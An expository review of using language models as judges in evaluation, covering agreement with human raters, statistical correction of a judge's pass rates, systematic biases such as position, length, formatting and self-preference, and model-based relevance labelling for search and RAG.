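Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three model judges rate replies from 25 models on five traits, such as how cautious or wordy they were. People agreed with one another only modestly about single replies, with intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When the ratings were averaged for each model, the correlation between people and judges was 0.51 across the five traits, ranging from 0.25 for deference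 (staying within the request and withholding opinions) to 0.63 for caution.

Those correlations would be higher if the human averages were less noisy. Contreras estimated the reliability of the averages by repeatedly splitting each model's human ratings into two random halves and comparing them. The reliability was between 0.31 and 0.62, so even a perfect judge's correlation with the human averages could not have exceeded 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. The correlation of 0.63 for caution is therefore close to the maximum, while the 0.25 for deference is less than half of what was possible.

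Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all go in the same direction. If a judge overrates one model's style in every reply, that model's average score will also be too high. A judge that ranks models well can still be unreliable on individual replies, so a company that uses one to block bad replies before customers see them needs to know how often the judge agrees with people on single replies.

Contreras also had the models answer a questionnaire about themselves. For responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, their answers correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and at only 0.18 with people's. With 25 models, the difference is barely significant, but it is another reason to check judges against people rather than other models.

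### Judging code without running it

Code allows a stricter test, because evaluators can run it to find out which verdicts are right. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 4,260 pairs of outputs for programming-contest problems, with one right and one wrong output in each pair. For code generation, three models wrote ten programs for each problem, and the researchers paired one that passed all the tests with one that failed. For code repair, the two candidates were attempts to fix a faulty program. For unit tests, each candidate gave an input and the output expected from a correct program, and one of the expected outputs was wrong.

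The judges had to pick the right candidate from each pair by reading, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers showed them each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
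| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.2% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 58.0% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.6% |

The judges that reason at length before answering did far better than the rest. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, beat Self-Taught-70B, which is almost nine times as large and specially trained to judge. Reasoning probably helps because finding a bug often means working through the program line by line with a particular input. Difficulty also affected accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right program for 92% of the easy problems but 78% of the hard ones.

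A judge's accuracy also depends on how subtle the mistakes in the wrong answers are. On the 73 coding pairs in JudgeBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95%. Jiang and colleagues explain that older benchmarks took their answers from weaker models such as GPT-4o, while their own benchmark uses answers from strong reasoning models, whose mistakes are subtler. A judge's accuracy on older models' answers may therefore overstate how well it will judge answers from newer models.

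Picking the better of two programs is also easier than deciding whether a single program works. In CodeJudgeBench, the judge can assume that exactly one of the two programs is right. Someone who gets merge_ranges from a chatbot has only one program, which may or may not work.

Crupi and colleagues tested eight judges on this harder task, using CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python problems. They first checked the benchmark's tests. In 59 problems the benchmark's own solution failed the tests, and in 27 others a function that was empty or returned a fixed value passed them. Removing these left 184 Java and 190 Python problems. The judges read the task description and one function, written by a person or a model, and decided whether the function was correct.

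GPT-4-turbo again did best overall, but its kappa with the test results was only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones. If 30% of a model's Java functions were correct, the judge would accept 22 correct functions and 35 wrong ones out of every 100, so only 38% of the functions it accepted would be correct.

The researchers read a sample of mistakes from all eight judges. Judges that accepted a wrong function had most often overlooked a bug (37%), such as the lack of a check for empty values that the description asked for. The most common reason for rejecting a correct function was that the judge had made something up (33%), for example by criticising a line that wasn't in the code.

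In a further experiment, they took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted and made two altered versions of each, one with a bug and one that did the same thing as the original but looked slightly different, for instance with a renamed variable. Both models rejected at least 88% of the versions with bugs. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless Java versions and 36% of the harmless Python ones, so part of its success at catching bugs may come from rejecting too much code.

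All of these judges date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the results on JudgeBench suggest that newer ones would do better. But if the code can run and good tests exist, there is little reason to have a model guess the result. A model judge is more useful when nobody has written tests, or when the program needs hardware or data that the evaluator doesn't have. Jiang and colleagues also point out that setting up a safe place to run code and running many candidates there can be expensive. A judge can then choose which candidates to run first, since an occasional wrong choice only wastes a run. Accepting a program on a judge's verdict alone is riskier, because a mistake puts broken code into use.

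### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Suppose a judge accepts 41% of one model's explanations and 55% of another's. These figures can differ from the true shares of good explanations, because the judge accepts some bad ones and rejects some good ones. An evaluator who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can work out the true shares.

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The evaluator estimates both by running the judge on a sample of outputs that people have labeled. If people label 100 explanations as good and 100 as bad, and the judge accepts 90 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%.

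Let $\theta$ be the true share of good outputs, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The judge then accepts a share

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

This is the same relationship as for faulty unit tests, with $1-q_1$ as the rate of false fails and $1-q_0$ as the rate of false passes. Solving it for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. For the model with a 41% pass rate, the correction gives (0.41 − 0.20)/0.70, or 30%. If 300 of 1,000 explanations are good, the judge accepts 270 of them and 140 of the 700 bad ones, which makes 410, or 41%. For the other model, the correction changes 55% to 50%, so the gap between the models is 20 points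 rather than 14.

The raw pass rate is too high for both models here. With these error rates, it is too high whenever fewer than two thirds of the outputs are good and too low whenever more are. For example, if 90% of a model's explanations were good, the judge would accept only 83%.

A raw rate may also be nearly right by luck. In the catalogue study, the judge made 24 mistakes on the labelled titles, 16 false negatives and 8 false positives. The overall rate shifted by only 4 points because the false positives offset half of the false negatives. With a different mix of titles, the two kinds of error might not offset each other.

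The denominator, $q_0+q_1-1$, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad outputs equally often. In the example it is 0.7, and for GPT-4-turbo on Java functions it was about 0.22. The correction divides by J, so when J is small, small errors in the other figures cause large errors in the result.

### How precise the corrected rate is

The sensitivity and specificity are estimates too, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. Apart from an adjustment for small samples, it rests on the variance

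$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, and people have labelled $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad ones. The terms on top are the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate, in its specificity and in its sensitivity.

With 1,000 judged explanations and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval for the model at 30% runs from about 21% to 39%. An evaluator who ignored the judge's mistakes would report 41%, plus or minus 3 points, and the true value would be far outside that range. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a somewhat worse judge, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true value except at a few levels of accuracy, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

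More verdicts from the judge wouldn't help much here, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. They affect the result mainly through the estimate of specificity, since most of this model's explanations are bad. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a few labels of each kind and then choosing how to divide the rest. In this example, their rule calls for labeling about twice as many bad explanations as good ones, which would make the interval slightly narrower than the current 9 points or so on either side.

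The correction fails when there are very few labels of one kind. In the catalogue study, the sample for the film collection MovieLens contained only three titles that weren't in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

A more basic objection is that people who can label a sample could use it to estimate the share of good outputs without the judge. If they labelled 200 randomly chosen explanations from the model, they would get 30%, give or take 6 points, which is more precise than the judge's corrected rate with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%, even with an unlimited number of outputs to judge. At 90%, the judge helps only if the true share of good outputs is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot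 Arena votes met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it.

### Reusing the labels for other models

If the judge's error rates were the same for every model, an evaluator could reuse a single labeled sample of 200 to correct the judge's pass rates for any number of models.

But a judge's error rates can change with the model it is judging. On the same problems in CodeJudgeBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right program 91% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written both programs, but only 70% of the time when it had written both itself. Suppose two models each write good explanations half the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones from either model. It also accepts 20% of the first model's bad explanations and 30% of the second's, which are more fluent. The pass rates are then 55% and 60%. If the evaluator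 corrects both with the first model's error rates, the results are 50% and 57%, so the correction widens the gap even though the models are equally good.

Fiedler compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. On biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points, so the whole interval favored the wrong model. The judge's error rates differed between the models, with a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better.

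Fiedler recommends reporting J for every model, and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. A large difference shows that the same error rates can't be used for different models, but a small difference doesn't prove that they can. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J were not statistically significant, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

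Researchers can't always check a model judge on every kind of case it's used for. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used a model to decide whether pairs of review comments made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, the model's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity was 97%. The researchers used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, including some that compared two human reviewers, but the labelled sample had no pairs of that kind. The paper describes the assumption that the rates also apply to them as plausible but untested.

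An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human labels. People label a random sample of one model's outputs, and the evaluator then adjusts the result according to how the judge's pass rate on that sample differs from its pass rate on all the outputs:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share of the sample that people accept, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge gets. If people accept 31% of the sample, and the judge accepts 43% of the sample but only 41% of all the outputs, the sample was probably slightly better than average. A $\lambda$ of 0.6 then lowers the estimate from 31% to 29.8%. The best value of $\lambda$ shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate is just the human figure.

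In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method that clearly put Gemma ahead, although its estimate of the lead, about 14 points, was too high. PPI++ needs new labels for each model, and Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if the share of good outputs differs between the labelled sample and the rest. That could happen if the evaluator labelled the sample months earlier, or picked difficult cases to study the judge's mistakes. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works with such a sample as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

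## Systematic errors of model judges and their corrections

Averaging many verdicts cancels out a judge's random mistakes but not its systematic errors, which go in the same direction every time. Suppose two models write equally good explanations of merge_ranges, but one always writes more, and the judge picks the longer explanation 60% of the time. After 100 comparisons, the wordier model has a win rate of about 60%, give or take 10 points, and an evaluator might attribute its lead to chance. After 10,000 comparisons, the win rate is still about 60%, but give or take 1 point, so the wordier model seems certain to be better even though the explanations are equally good.

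To find a model judge's systematic errors, evaluators change something that shouldn't affect its verdict, such as the order of the answers, and check whether the verdict changes. Repeating the same comparison doesn't expose these errors, because the judge will probably make them again.

### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To test for it, evaluators show the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. Norman and colleagues did this with 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first differed from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models weren't always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4o.

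Qwen 3 8B also gave the most repeatable verdicts, agreeing with itself at 0.992 (1 is perfect) when it judged the same pairs again in the same order. Gemini 2.5 Flash came next at 0.988, with a position bias of 0.125. Repeatability doesn't measure position bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly.

Swapping the answers changed Qwen's verdict on only 18.9% of pairs. If a judge calls no ties, each pair with a consistent verdict gives one win to each position, so even if all the changed verdicts favoured the same position, it would win just 59% of the time. Taken literally, the published figure of 0.192 means that one position won 69% of the time. The figure may instead be the gap between the two positions' win rates, or ties may have affected it.

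Harder questions make most judges more sensitive to the order of the answers. The average share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's share tripled to 38%. The share fell from about 4% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The position a judge favours can depend on the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually picked the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders. Order affected GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 329 pairs, and on 273 of these it chose whichever summary came second both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but order affected its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose the second summary both times on 794 of these and the first both times on one.

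A test for bias also has to be hard enough to reveal it. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. But each pair in that test contained the same answer twice, and a judge that detects the duplicate can call a tie.

The usual correction is to have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders, keep the verdict if it is the same, and record a tie otherwise. Suppose an evaluator compares two models on 100 requests and always shows model A's answer first. On 60 requests, the judge would pick the same answer in either order, A's on 30 and B's on 30. On the other 40, the answers are equally good and the judge picks whichever comes first, so A wins 70 to 30. When the evaluator swaps the order, B wins those 40 instead, so they are recorded as ties and each model is left with 30 wins.

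Recording a tie when a judge's choice changes with the order of the options sometimes discards a real difference that the judge noticed. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges chose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes picked the sound design in only one of the two orders. Another model checked its reasons and judged that, in 92% of those cases, it had spotted the flaw when it chose correctly.

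Wang and colleagues keep more of the information in the judge's answers by adding up its probabilities from both orders. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, its two verdicts conflict, but A wins with a total of 1.3 to B's 0.7.

When a judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, the share of conflicting verdicts can show whether position bias or only noise is the cause. If the judge picks the answer it considers better with probability $p$ each time, whatever the order, its two verdicts conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. If it instead picks the first position with probability $q$, regardless of what the answers say, they conflict with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is at least one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges from older families of open models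 and found conflicts on 55.4% of pairs. Gemma 2's rate was 78.8%, which is what a judge would produce if it picked the first answer 88% of the time regardless of what the answers say.

When a model judge grades one answer at a time, the order of the answers can't bias it, but the order in which the prompt lists the possible grades still can. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) corrects for this on a five-point scale by grading each answer ten times, rotating the list so that each grade appears equally often in each position.

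### Length and formatting

Length bias is a tendency to favour longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. According to Norman and colleagues, the effects that researchers reported in 2023 accounted for 20–40% of the variance in verdicts. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research in which GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, introduced a length-controlled win rate in 2024. It uses a regression to estimate how much length contributes to winning. In simplified form,

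$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,d$$

where $P$ is the chance of winning, $d$ is the difference in length, $b$ is the effect of length and $a$ is everything else. Setting $d$ to zero gives the win rate the model would have with answers as long as the baseline's. A raw win rate of 60% makes the left side 0.41. If length accounts for 0.30 of this, 0.11 remains, which is a win rate of 53%. The correction brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena. But it can also penalise answers that are longer because they are more complete.

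In 2026 Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias is now a much smaller practical concern, but warn against applying the result beyond their setting of one pairwise prompt on MT-Bench.

A correlation near zero between answer length and a judge's verdicts also doesn't prove that the judge is fair. If the longer answers in a set are mostly better, a fair judge will pick them more often. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that people chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of the usable MT-Bench comparisons. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with people on about 80% of untied pairs or more, so it is surprising that their verdicts didn't lean towards longer answers too.

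A controlled experiment avoids the problem by changing only the length. Soumik took 50 answers, expanded each to about 2.8 times its length without improving it, and had judges compare the two versions, so the right verdict was always a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. Soumik tested formatting the same way, comparing plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and bullet points. The table lists these scores alongside the correlations Norman and colleagues found for the same models.

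| Judge | Length correlation on MT-Bench | Preference for padded answers | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five judges clearly favoured padding, although their correlations on MT-Bench were close to zero. Claude's −0.12 reflects a difference of only six verdicts and may be due to chance. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was better, picking a complete answer over a cut-off one at least 88% of the time.

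On 30 of the pairs, two people chose Markdown only 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. This suggests that those judges prefer Markdown more than its readability justifies. An evaluator who doesn't want formatting to count can strip it from both answers before judging.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) separates length from quality in another way, which requires knowing the right verdicts. It takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 90% of the time when the better answer is longer, and 70% when it is shorter, has a length bias of 20 points.

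### Self-preference

Model judges often give their own answers high marks. They may be biased, or the answers may be good. If one model writes the best explanations of merge_ranges, a fair judge will prefer them even when that model is the judge.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate the two by subtracting independent "gold" scores from the scores that a judge gives its own answers. If the judge's scores average 8 and the gold scores average 7.5, the bias is 0.5.

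Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that this kind of correction isn't enough. A model usually gives wrong answers to questions that are hard for it, and it is likely to misjudge answers to those questions too, whichever model wrote them. To account for this, they replaced the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question and compared the votes. On AlpacaEval questions, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own worse answers a 37.6% chance of being better than the rival answer, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' worse answers. Gemma 2 9B gave its own a 43.5% chance, 22.9 points more than it gave other models'. Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average.

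*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) tested whether model judges favor their own choices when writing style is removed. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then rated all the selections, which weren't labeled by source. Seven models rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 gave its own 4.88 out of 7 and the others 3.79, but most of the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the researchers found that models rated their own selections 0.003 points higher overall.

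A judge may still favour text that resembles its own. Awuni and colleagues had four judges compare answers from all four of their model families, excluding answers the judge itself had written. Each judge gave its own family a larger share of the available votes than the other three judges gave that family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing judges on the same family accounts for differences in answer quality. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7% of the available votes, about the same as it gave the other families on average, but Yi answers were the weakest and the other judges gave them only 42.1%, which is 7.6 points less. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen answers by 16 points over other families' answers, but by only 7.6 points compared with the other judges, because Qwen's answers were the strongest.

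Familiarity may explain much of this. On average, the judges gave each word of same-family answers about twice the probability they gave each word of other answers. When the researchers added these probabilities to their statistical model, the effect of family shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the bias, since good answers may also be easier to predict.

Not every test finds a family bias. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, compared judges of a dental-hygiene coach with a control judge from another family and detected none. They tested only two small coaching models and had no expert grades, so they could have missed a bias of a few points. A bias that small matters mainly when the models' scores are close, as in one snapshot of AlpacaEval's top ten, where neighbouring models were typically 1.1 points apart.

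### Wording and labels

Evaluators usually choose one wording for the judging prompt, although others would be just as good. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by giving 25 judges 880 items, each under two wordings, and repeating every prompt unchanged. If a judge gives the same answer on 96% of items when the prompt is repeated and on 90% when it is reworded, the effect of rewording is 6 points. The effect was largest for rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, roughly three times as large as for the next task. The other tasks, such as checking facts or picking the better answer, offered only two options.

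In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found larger effects with five prompt wordings and five judges. They measured agreement with a version of kappa for several raters. Kappa was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same, but averaged 0.28 across the wordings for open-ended quality. It was 0.80 for people who received the same rewordings.

Some of their wordings differ slightly in meaning. One covers whether a reply is understandable and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", and a clumsy reply could be understandable without being easy to comprehend. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict on 92% of 299 conversations after the prompt's format and instructions changed. Different judges agreed on only 77–90%, so in that study the choice of judge mattered more than the prompt.

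Evaluators can reduce the effect by combining verdicts from several wordings. Using five wordings costs five times as much as using one, but Subasic and colleagues got 86% of the benefit for about twice the cost by using the extra wordings selectively. Neither method removes errors that the judge makes under every wording.

Telling a judge who wrote an answer can also change the score it gives. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled the story selections as the judge's "own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "own selection" label raised the average score from about 4.5 to 4.9, whether or not it was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under that label.

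*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) studies how seeing another system's decision affects a judge. Entity alignment means finding records in two databases that refer to the same thing. For example, a record for the film *The Fast and the Furious* does not match a record for the whole film series. A system labels each pair of records a match or a non-match, and the judge scores from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supports that label. Reversing the label without changing the evidence moved the score by more than 2 points in 53–99% of pairs.

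Ravideshik and Kejriwal point out that a change in score when the label is flipped doesn't prove bias, since a judge that gives 9 to a correct label should give much less to the opposite one. The clearest sign of bias came from a dataset of near-identical names. With a minimal prompt, in 70–80% of pairs the judges scored one system higher when its label was a match than when it was a non-match. An accurate judge would do this in about half the pairs at most, because it should score the correct label higher.

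When the judges didn't see the label and had to decide whether the records matched, they did very well on databases with distinctive names. But this is a different task from checking a label, and most of the non-matching pairs were random and therefore easy. The remedy is to hide labels that the judge doesn't need, such as model names, though a judge that checks a decision still needs to see that decision.

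### Panels, rubrics and reference answers

Using judges from several developers dilutes a bias that only one judge has. If one of four judges adds 8 points to its own family's score, the panel's average for that family is 2 points too high, which can still affect close results. On Awuni and colleagues' panels, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel when one judge shared a family with one of the candidates. A panel does little to reduce a bias that most of its judges share, such as the preference for Markdown.

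Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges' mistakes have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

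independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or 2.2 votes. However many judges an evaluator added, the total could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new judges made different mistakes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Many of the items were ones that people disagree about, but the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench too.

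Itemised rubrics make judges rely less on general impressions, but judges can still be lenient with their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with detailed rubrics. One small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong self-preference. The bias was relatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. A criterion such as "explains why the sorting comes first" should therefore be less prone to this bias than "explains the function clearly".

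Soumik combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and order swapping. On MT-Bench this raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were not statistically significant. Some of the gain may come from the judges calling more ties, which people also do. Since people often chose the longer answer on MT-Bench, better agreement with them doesn't show that a judge has stopped favouring longer answers.

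Reference answers, which make judges more accurate on factual questions, may also make them less sensitive to wording. In Subasic and colleagues' tests, kappa across wordings averaged 0.28 when judges assessed open-ended quality, 0.47 when they compared answers with a known correct one, and 0.69 when they checked answers against evidence. But a reference explanation of merge_ranges doesn't specify how much the judge should value brevity or bullet points, so those biases remain. A reference that wrongly describes the function as sorting by end date may also lead the judge to mark down every explanation that gets it right.

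## Relevance and how models rate it

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has used language models for most of its offline quality measurements since late 2022, alongside expert human labellers, as Thomas, Spielman and colleagues report in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2023). The models rate relevance, meaning how well a document or passage meets the need behind a query. A rating's meaning depends on how the judging prompt defines that need.

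### On the topic, an answer, or useful

Suppose a programmer types "how to merge overlapping date ranges in Python" into a search engine, which returns this passage:

> Merging overlapping date ranges is a common task in Python.

The passage is on topic and repeats nearly every word of the query, but it doesn't answer the question. Another passage might say, "Put the periods in order of their first day, then join each one to the one before if they share a day." This answers the question with hardly any of the query's words. But it may still be useless to this programmer, who might already know the method and want a library function that does it.

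An answer can also be false. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) give the example of a page that recommends lemons in response to the query "do lemons cure cancer?" The page is on topic and answers the query, but they say a judge should mark it non-relevant because the answer is unlikely to be true.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that NIST has run for more than 30 years, counts a document as relevant if it is "on-topic and of potential value to the user". A passage that only repeats the query fails this standard. Thomas and colleagues go further and ask whether a result is useful to the particular person who searched. Other people may misread what that person wanted. For example, if someone types a website's name just to get there, labellers who don't realise this won't reward a search engine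 for returning the site.

In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) have a model grade a passage separately on four criteria before giving it an overall label. Topicality is whether the passage is about the same subject as the whole query, and exactness is how precisely it answers the query. Coverage is how much of the passage is about the query, and contextual fit is whether it gives relevant background. A passage that only repeats the query should score highest on topicality and coverage but zero on exactness, and a single overall grade would hide that difference.

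### Sources, answers and citations

Many chatbots now search for passages and then write an answer that cites them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Evaluating such a chatbot requires rating the answer as well as the passages, because the answer may leave out information from the passages or cite them for claims they don't contain.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an evaluation of such systems. A user asks how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business. One passage gets the top grade for relevance because it covers college scholarships, racial integration and the influence of business. But it doesn't support a sentence about how COVID-19 disrupted training and sponsorship, although that sentence is also relevant to the request.

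The evaluation therefore graded answers in two more ways. People checked each answer against a list of essential facts to measure how much of the request it met. They also compared each sentence with the first passage it cited to measure support. The two scores can differ widely. The entry with the best support score, 0.84 out of 1, fully covered only 6% of the essential facts. The entry that covered the most facts, 39%, had a support score of 0.36. An answer that copies sentences from its sources will be well supported even if it misses most of what the user asked for.

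### How evaluators score a search system

Evaluators compare search systems using a test collection, which consists of documents, queries, and labels for how relevant a document is to a query. Each system returns a ranked list of documents for every query, and a formula converts the labels of the listed documents into a score.

Nobody can label every document for every query, since TREC's 2024 collection alone has 113.5 million passages. The organisers instead take the highest-ranked results from each system, such as the top 20, and have people label only this pool. In an earlier evaluation, TREC-8, the pool for 50 queries still held more than 86,000 documents, and Faggioli and colleagues report that labelling it took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000.

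Evaluators usually count unlabelled documents as irrelevant, which can be unfair to a system that finds good documents nobody labelled. In *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), the labels covered 90.2% of the system's top 30 documents, and the rest counted as irrelevant.

The usual score is nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. It starts from the grades of the documents in the list and gives less weight to those further down. If $g_i$ is the grade of the document in position $i$, and the evaluator looks at the first $k$ positions, then

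$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Suppose a system returns three passages with grades of 3, 0 and 2. The divisors for the first three positions are 1, 1.58 and 2, so the DCG is 3 + 0 + 1, or 4. The best order would have been 3, 2, 0, with a DCG of 3 + 1.26 + 0, or 4.26. The nDCG is 4 divided by 4.26, or 0.94.

The ideal list normally includes documents that the system missed. If the pool held another passage with a grade of 3, the ideal list would be 3, 3, 2, with a DCG of 5.89, and the system's nDCG would fall to 0.68. Some evaluators use $2^{g}-1$ in place of the grade, which gives more weight to the best documents. A system's overall score is its average nDCG over all queries.

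Researchers test whether a model's labels can replace human ones by scoring the same systems with each set of labels and comparing the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of system pairs the rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If tau is 0.9, the rankings agree on 95% of the pairs.

### Early comparisons with human labels

In February 2023, Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel all 10,828 question–passage pairs that people had labelled for a 2021 TREC evaluation. Each label cost about one cent, compared with 25 cents for a human label in a similar task. GPT-3.5 labelled as relevant only 42% of the passages that people considered relevant. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.26, half the 0.52 that an older study had found between two groups of people.

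Yet the ranking of the 63 systems changed fairly little. Thomas and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.76 to 0.86 for this experiment, and the top system stayed the same. In a similar experiment with two sets of human labels, tau was 0.90. GPT-3.5's labels separated the systems slightly less well, with a statistically significant difference in nDCG for 69% of pairs, compared with 74% for the human labels.

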